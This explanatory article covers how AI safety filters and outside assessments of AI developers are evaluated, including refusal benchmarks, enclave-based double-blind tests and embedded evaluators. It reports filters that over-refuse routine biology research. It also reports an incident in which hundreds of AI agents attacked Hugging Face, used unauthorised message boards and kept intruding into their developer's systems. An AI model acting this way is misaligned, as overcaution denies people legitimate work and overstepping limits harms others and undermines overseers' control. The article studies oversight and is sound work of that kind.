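The filter missed five messages, and a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 98.5% of the time. But a filter that missed 200 messages, with a recall of 32%, would also produce a sample with no missed messages more than half the time. If the sample included a single missed message, the estimated number of misses would rise from zero to 332, and estimated recall would fall to 22%. To show by random sampling that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to label about a quarter of a million unflagged messages and find none harmful.

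Targeted sampling makes better use of the labels by concentrating them where harm is likely. Suppose the filter is meant to stop help with chemical and biological weapons, and only 20,000 of the unflagged messages concern chemistry or biology. If the team uses all 3,000 labels on these and finds no harm, at most about 20 harmful messages remain among them, and recall is at least 95 / 115 = 83%. This holds only if the other 976,000 messages contain no harm, so the screen that selects messages by topic should be broad, and the team should also label some messages outside it. The screen should be independent of the filter, or it may miss the same messages.

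The filter's own score can also guide the sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this for a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms, where most paragraphs are about something else. Each simulated sample took 60 items from each of ten score bands and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036. This works when the score ranks items reasonably well. If a filter gives some harmful messages very low scores, sampling just below the threshold will not find them.

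*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) combines score bands with blinding. It checks a program that flagged photographs of the same person in the training and test data of face recognition systems. The researchers sampled 10 flagged cases from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where they expected the most mistakes. The cases appeared in random order without the score, band or identifier, and the analysis weighted each band by its size. Because the sample included only flagged cases, the check measured precision but not recall.

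The organisers can measure how well reviewers detect harm by planting known harmful messages in the batch. This also helps keep reviewers alert when fewer than 1% of the other messages are harmful. If reviewers catch only 80 of 100 planted messages, the upper limit on missed messages in the example rises from 996 to 996 / 0.8 = 1,245. The planted messages have to look like real traffic, and the team must leave them out when it calculates the filter's results.

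The team can also send planted messages through the filter itself. If the filter flags 285 of 300, its recall on them is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. This estimate is far more precise than any the 3,000 random messages could provide, but it applies only to the kinds of harm that were planted. People who helped to train the filter will tend to write messages it already recognises, so other people should write them, preferably based on records of real misuse.

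### Matched pairs

A filter that flags every mention of poison will catch most requests for help poisoning someone, so high recall doesn't show that a filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Evaluators can test this directly with matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request on one topic that are as similar as possible in vocabulary, length and detail. For example, they could pair "Which cleaning products should I store apart?" with "Which cleaning products should I mix to make my neighbour ill?"

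Suppose a filter gives these results on 100 pairs:

| | Harmless request flagged | Harmless request passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request flagged | 30 | 60 |
| Harmful request passed | 4 | 6 |

Recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 34%. Youden's J summarises the two:

J = recall − false-positive rate = 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56

With matched pairs, J is also the share of pairs in which the filter flagged only the harmful request, minus the share in which it flagged only the harmless one: (60 − 4) / 100. A filter that flags everything or nothing has a J of 0. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts built from public databases of drug targets and proteins, uses J because a refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model refuses the right prompts. But J ignores the base rate, so the filter in the main example has a J of 0.946, close to the maximum of 1, even though 97.7% of its flags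 are wrong.

Whoever writes a pair knows which request is supposed to be harmful, so the reference labels need a blinded check. An organiser splits up the pairs, shuffles all the requests and gives them to experts who have not seen the writer's labels. If the experts disagree with the writer, the team should record the pair before revising or dropping it, because disputed pairs are often the closest to the boundary, and any filter will look better without them. The team should also check whether a simple program can separate the two kinds of request by length or common words alone, because if it can, the filter can too.

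XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) established the refusal of harmless prompts as something to measure. FORTRESS followed in 2025 with adversarial prompts and benign counterparts in areas such as weapons and political violence, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). *BioTIER* introduced one of two recent benchmarks for biology, which is a hard case for filters because vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same vocabulary.

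### More refusals for routine work than for risky work

The other biology benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents on 61 "Routine" tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, fictional requests that contain a biological hazard. Sixteen combinations of a commercial model and the software that runs it attempted each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, and nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more on one set also tended to refuse more on the other (r = 0.91).

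Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had processed the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

The benchmark's design partly explains why models refused more Routine tasks than Red-Team tasks. The two sets are paired, but their individual tasks are not matched. Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while Red-Team tasks contain few obvious warning words, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary will do worse than chance. The result is good evidence that current filters react to vocabulary, but it does not show how they handle typical harmful requests, many of which are probably more explicit.

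The reference labels came from the 14 specialists who wrote the tasks. Colleagues reviewed the tasks for technical accuracy and suitability, but Wintermute et al. do not report hiding the intended set from these reviewers. The Routine labels have some outside support, since each task refers to a published study in which it would have been relevant. Even so, the researchers say that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal agent should never refuse. They treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness, so the 74% refusal rate should not be read as a false-positive rate. Outside experts could label all 107 tasks in random order, without seeing the set names, to show how many of the refused tasks they would have allowed.

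About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced nothing usable, and the researchers counted these as not blocked, which may make the refusal rates slightly too low. The study came from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, and the tests ran on LatchBio's platform. Companies that want AI to do biological work have an interest in showing that filters obstruct it.

The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether they should accept each task, instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the Routine tasks, so some of this improvement may come from greater strictness rather than better judgement. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs that few of the models' own decisions were left to study.

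In a follow-up, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, researchers tested six openly available filters on their own, using 33 of the Red-Team tasks and 40 of the Routine ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged the most threats:

| Filter | Red-Team tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
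| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |

With so few tasks, the margin of error for Llama Guard 4's J is also about 0.21, so this test barely shows that the filter is better than chance. Its stated reasons were less accurate than its verdicts. It cited its weapons category, which includes biological weapons, 34 times on legitimate research and only 3 times on threats. It flagged most of the threats for suspected misuse of code instead. The tasks that the filters most often wrongly refused named a disease. For example, four of the six filters refused work on a diagnostic test for Ebola.

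### BioTIER and the question of who decides

Marshall and colleagues, who work mainly at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built BioTIER from single questions instead of long tasks. It has 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval in three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers were blinded to the intended label. If the reviewers knew the label, it may have anchored their judgments, and requiring consensus would not prevent that.

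A jury of three language models then decided whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. All three agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. The jury measured only whether a model refused, so the benchmark's main weakness is in the labels that specify which requests should be refused.

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and also refused the most high-risk prompts, 96.4%. Its false-positive rate on this set is 23.7%, or about 34 of the 144 prompts. Most of the harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were about borderline topics, such as general questions about biosafety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals as misjudgements of borderline prompts, not blanket refusals of biology. That is plausible, but specialists are also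 most likely to disagree about such prompts, and blinded labels would help to show how many of the refusals were errors. The harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and less practical than the high-risk ones, which may make the two groups easier for a model to tell apart than matched pairs would be.

The two benchmarks seem to give different pictures of how common over-refusal is. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but, together with its filter, refused 44% of BioSecBench-Refusal's Routine tasks. One reason is that an agent's task has many steps and comes with data, so it contains more material that could trigger a filter. Another is that the reference labels follow different policies. BioTIER's "refuse" set includes 149 prompts on dual-use research, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, which SecureBio would allow only for verified scientists.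 In BioSecBench-Refusal, a similar request could count as Routine if it came from a published study. Blocking it would then be a false positive there but correct under BioTIER's policy. Blinding cannot resolve this difference, since reviewers need to know which policy to apply.

A score also applies only to the version of the filter tested, on the date of the test. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Results for the harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. In April, SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with its biology filter switched off, and said it could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse.

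Developers have begun to report results for both halves of the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, does so and warns that a high refusal rate does not measure how many legitimate biology requests are refused.

### Anthropic's classifiers on test sets and in use

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on artificial examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first versions appear in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), and their successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026). The filters concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, except for one version that covers only chemical weapons:

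| Version | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Real traffic | About 44% refused |
| 2025 improved version | Real traffic | About 1.74% refused |
| 2025 chemical version | 5,000 real conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without it |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% flagged |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% flagged |
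| 2025 chemical version | 1,000 chatbot queries about chemistry | 3.4 points more refusals than without it |
| 2026 final version | One month of real traffic | 0.05% flagged |

The chemical version's false positive rate varies by a factor of nearly 70, depending on what the researchers tested it on. The rates are compatible because few users ask graduate-level chemistry questions. If 0.5% of messages concern chemistry and the filter wrongly blocks 3.4% of those, it wrongly blocks 0.017% of all traffic. The average user would never notice, but a chemist who sends 100 chemistry messages a week would have three or four blocked. A low rate for all traffic can therefore hide frequent errors for a small group, while the rate on GPQA greatly overstates how often the filter wrongly blocks everyone else.

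Developers sometimes use a test set to choose a filter's threshold, so the false-positive rate on that set is not a finding. Sharma and colleagues set the chemical version's threshold to add no more than 5 points to the false-positive rate on OR-Bench, so a low rate there shows mainly that they met their own limit. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three earlier designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic. The WildChat rate was therefore higher than the rate in use, but the gap was far smaller than with GPQA.

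Anthropic reported that the increase of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The filter may still have had an effect. If the researchers ran the same conversations with and without the filter, and the filter caused all 19 extra refusals, the true increase is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (Cunningham and colleagues) reports that the 2026 system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38 percentage points. The comparison is indirect because the original figure came from a filter for chemical weapons alone and measured the increase in refusals over a model that already refused some requests, whereas 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also built a version of the older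 design with newer thresholds, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system's rate is only 32% lower than that, so most of the 87% drop may come from changes other than the new design.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe the 0.05% as the share of queries refused, without limiting it to harmless ones. They measured it in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026. The false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, since wrongly flagged queries are included in that share. But the figure isn't enough to calculate precision. In a million queries, the filter would flag 500. If 95 of those were harmful, as in the main example, precision would be 19%, about eight times the example's 2.3%. If only one were harmful, it would be 0.2%. To estimate precision, Anthropic could have reviewers label a few hundred flagged queries, mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing the filter's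 verdicts.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from June 2026, recommends that developers publish results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends assessing each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different filters for the public and for verified researchers. A chemist could then look up the false-positive rate for the service they use, though that rate would still depend on who labelled the prompts as benign.

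## Opening an evaluation to outside challenge

A developer that blinds its reviewers, tests its auditors and publishes its filter's false-positive rate can still have chosen every prompt and policy behind those results. Outsiders can challenge those choices by bringing a test the developer has not seen, examining the evidence behind its claims, or reporting failures they find.

### Keeping the test secret

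An outside organisation that wants to test a commercial model normally sends its prompts through the developer's own service, so the developer receives the whole test. The prompts may then end up in training data, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts, but the evaluator cannot easily check that the developer complied. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the model on its own machines, but it would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers rarely share.

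Evaluators can also use secret prompts to measure how much a developer gains from seeing a test. Suppose an evaluator splits 2,000 prompts at random and publishes half of them. A year later, a new model gives unsafe answers to 4% of the published prompts and 9% of the secret ones. The difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably trained the model on the published prompts or on close copies.

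In August 2026, five organisations announced a pilot that hid the prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Google DeepMind supplied the model, and OpenMined supplied PySyft, a program for working with private data. The prompts came from MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out the AILuminate test.

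### The enclave and its signed record

The pilot ran in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

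Encryption alone would not protect the prompts, because a program inside the enclave could copy them and send them out. Both sides need to know exactly which software is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the system computes a hash of it, and the chip signs a record of the hashes. If the software is public and anyone can rebuild it into an identical file, each side can compute the expected hashes and upload its secrets only if they all match the signed record. If the software is not public, the record shows only that some fixed program is running, not what it does.

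Each side may also have trade secrets in its code. The developer needs code to run the model, and the evaluator may need code to analyse the answers. Trask and colleagues' design lets either side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

The full procedure has seven steps:

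1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare the model, the prompts and their code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege.
3. Each party requests the signed record of the software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test.
5. Each party uploads its real material.
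6. Each party reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out sections, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen, or to both.

AVERI used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute brought its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work but does not show how safe the model is. They say the procedure needs less than 5% more computing, and name legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. A 2024 trial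 with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five test items.

### Who still has to be trusted

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, and its services signed and verified the record of the software. AVERI therefore relied on the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, and on a check that Google itself carried out. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

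They also admit that some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and that replacing it would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect this code and that nobody could restrict it to the agreed list of functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. Even with these gaps, the arrangement protects prompts better than sending them to Google in plain text. Using another company's cloud would remove much of the overlap in Google's roles.

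The signed record also does not prove that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. A developer could do the same on a test with secret prompts. To prevent this, the parties can agree beforehand to test a fixed number of versions and have the evaluator publish every score. The evaluator can also pick a few prompts it is willing to reveal, send them to both the enclave and the public service, and compare the answers.

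### Graders who know the model

In this pilot, "double-blind" means that neither organisation sees the other's secrets. Unlike blinding in a clinical trial, this does not blind the people who judge the results. AVERI's staff graded the outputs in the AILuminate test. They presumably knew that Gemini had written them, since it was the only model in the test, and Trask and colleagues mention no attempt to hide this.

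An evaluator could blind the graders by running several models in the enclave, including an older version of the one under test. The enclave would shuffle the answers and conceal which model wrote each one until the graders had locked their labels. The graders should work for the evaluator or a third party, because they need to read the prompts to understand the answers, and the test would no longer be secret if the developer's staff read them.

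### From employee-like access to four assessments

A secret test can show that a model fails, but not whether the developer already knew about the failure or whether the developer's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved during training. Outsiders have to examine the developer's records to answer questions like these.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

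OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the four organisations involved:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed claims and selected models |
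| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

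These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff. She told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI may therefore decide not to contact the team.

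*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of an assessor's team. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, who then accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

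OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list and may request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

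The critics are right that these assessments are not what Altman promised. The assessments could still produce important findings, because each has a specific subject and access to material that outsiders rarely see. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and question versions of the model saved during training. But an assessment of one run provides little evidence about the others, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

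Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict assessors' access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used one of METR's access keys for three weeks. METR had also mistakenly exposed a database containing sensitive model data, though it found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information in either case. Such risks justify making assessors work on the developer's premises and machines, but they are a weaker reason for choosing which employees an assessor may interview.

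### Six days at OpenAI

An earlier investigation shows how such terms affect what outsiders can find. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could establish about the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them under contract.

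OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from the models. OpenAI limited the scope to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded unauthorised message boards that its agents had been using since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that this later intrusion was probably more important for understanding the incident's severity than the part the investigators could examine.

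The investigators could read the agents' records only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first allowed them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. Before the investigation, METR had asked that outsiders be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

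The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way tends to leave out agents that used the message board without obviously joining the attack. After the investigators noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the board. To check this larger set, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts were incomplete. Other assessors could use the same method to check evidence selected by a developer, if they have a second record to compare it with. If they can trace all 100 items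 in a random sample, at most about 3% of the full record is likely to be missing.

Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk told The Indian Express that these analysis agents were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. The experiments on self-preference show why an LLM judge from the same family as the model under review is a poor choice. The investigators could have had an unrelated, openly available model analyse a sample of the transcripts on OpenAI's premises to see whether its conclusions differed.

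METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that the work used about $400,000 in credits. Without this free access, three people could hardly have processed so much text in six days. But the access came from the company under investigation, and it made one of that company's models the obvious tool for the analysis.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work, and the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI had kept more control over an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. METR (2026), which carried out that evaluation, disclosed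 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication.

### How an honest outsider becomes biased

METR declined a fee but still faced pressure. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main conclusions. An assessor who needs the developer's cooperation for the next investigation has much the same interest in the verdict as a contractor who hopes to be rehired. The interest is stronger when the developer is also a client, as with Accenture, or a possible buyer. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined.

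The choice of assessors can also bias an evaluation, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten organisations would estimate the chance of a serious incident at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, an average of 11%. If the developer invites the four whose previous work has been most reassuring, and these four have the lowest estimates, the published average will be 5%. A public body could avoid this by drawing assessors at random from a list of qualified organisations and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

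Restrictions on access tend to make a model look safer, because assessors cannot report what they had no time or permission to find. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. NPR compares this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An assessor can reduce this effect by publishing what it asked for and did not receive.

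Letting developers block publication can make the published findings look more favourable than the full set. If ten of 20 assessments are unfavourable and developers block half of those, readers will see ten favourable reports and five unfavourable ones. Apollo's terms offer some protection against this. OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

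### An estimate before the developer's conclusion

Outside assessors often know from the start which answer the developer hopes for. Apollo will examine four claims, each worded as the reassuring answer. One is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. Transluce will receive the test results it is supposed to judge together with documents from OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. Such documents contain useful facts but can also anchor an assessor's judgement, as the first examiner's conclusion seems to have done in the field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons.

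To reduce this effect, assessors can apply sequential unmasking to the developer's whole argument. They first receive the records and results without the developer's interpretation, along with a neutral question such as "How often did training reward subversion?" Each assessor privately writes down an estimate, a range and the evidence that would change their mind. They lock these answers before discussing them or opening the safety case. Afterwards they can revise their estimates, giving a reason for each change.

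Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring misses 2% of serious misbehaviour. An assessor who has not seen this figure estimates 10% from the raw records, then reads the safety case and lowers her estimate to 4%. The revision is probably justified if she cites a test that was missing from her records, but if she cites only the developer's confidence, readers can give more weight to her first estimate. If she had read the safety case first, she would have reported only one figure, perhaps 3% or 4%, and readers could not have told how much of it came from her own analysis.

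This procedure hides the developer's figures and arguments, but not the general direction of its opinion, since every assessor knows that a developer would like its model to be safe. Embedded assessors will also hear their hosts' views in conversation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, so its final wording could not influence theirs. But they had asked OpenAI's researchers for their impressions, and OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work for its report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken. Nobody seems to have measured how much reading a developer's conclusion changes an AI assessor's estimate, though assessors who lock their first estimates would produce the necessary data.

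### Reports from anyone

Invited assessors can examine only what their contracts cover, whereas millions of users may come across failures that nobody thought to look for. Software companies have long encouraged outsiders to report flaws. Many publish a disclosure policy setting out where people can report a flaw and when they may make it public, and some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. When an independent researcher reported a flaw that exposed METR's database, METR took the faulty part offline and paid a bounty. Attackers had already been probing that part, apparently without noticing the flaw.

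This system is harder to apply to AI failures. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at an October 2024 workshop, summarised on the blog Freedom to Tinker, that computer security testing has rules about whom to tell and when, but that he had improvised with AI flaws. A flaw in a model, for instance, may affect every company that has built a product on it, and it is unclear whom the finder should tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure that includes a procedure for ruling on disputed reports.

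Adjudication is important because companies usually decide for themselves whether a report is valid, and rejecting one saves them the bounty and leaves them with one fewer known failure. For example, a company might receive 400 reports and accept 60. An outside reviewer then judges a random 50 of the 340 rejected reports, mixed with some accepted ones, without seeing the company's decisions or the reporters' names. If the reviewer finds 5 of the 50 valid, the company has probably rejected about 34 valid reports, though the true number could be anywhere from about 11 to 74. Reporters benefit from having their reports accepted even when they are invalid, so the batch also needs accepted reports to show how many were invalid.

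The number of valid reports, like a red team's success rate, is a poor measure of how safe a model is. It also depends on which failures the company pays for. A programme that pays only for harmful outputs will attract few reports about harmless requests that the safety filter blocked, so a company that wants to find false positives has to invite those reports too.

Researchers may also keep quiet about a failure because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their account. Speakers at the workshop called for safe harbours, which protect people who test a system in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covers security testing but needs to explicitly cover research on other risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Deb Raji, an experienced auditor, said that AI auditors also lack protection against retaliation,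 according to a second Freedom to Tinker post. Without such protection, the people most likely to report failures will be those who have little to lose or whose employer is willing to defend them.

### Audits required by law

The arrangements between developers and outside assessors described so far are voluntary. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI cites this commitment as one reason for its November programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord introduced no government regulation.

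Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual safety audits by independent third parties. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, an auditor must check each year whether such a developer complies with its published safety framework. The full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). From 2027, the law also prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports.

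California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers but not independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. The Illinois law is consistent with that report because its audits, which have not started, will check whether a developer follows its framework rather than test its models. The framework must describe how the developer uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), but a developer could still pass its audit by following a weak framework.

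The industry group TechNet objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach highly subjective verdicts without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both points have some force, because an auditor can more easily check whether a promised test took place than whether it was good enough. The developer also hires its own auditor, so the law does not remove the bias that comes from the developer choosing the auditor and the auditor wanting repeat business.

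In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike an embedded assessor, a party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order a company to produce documents it would prefer to withhold.
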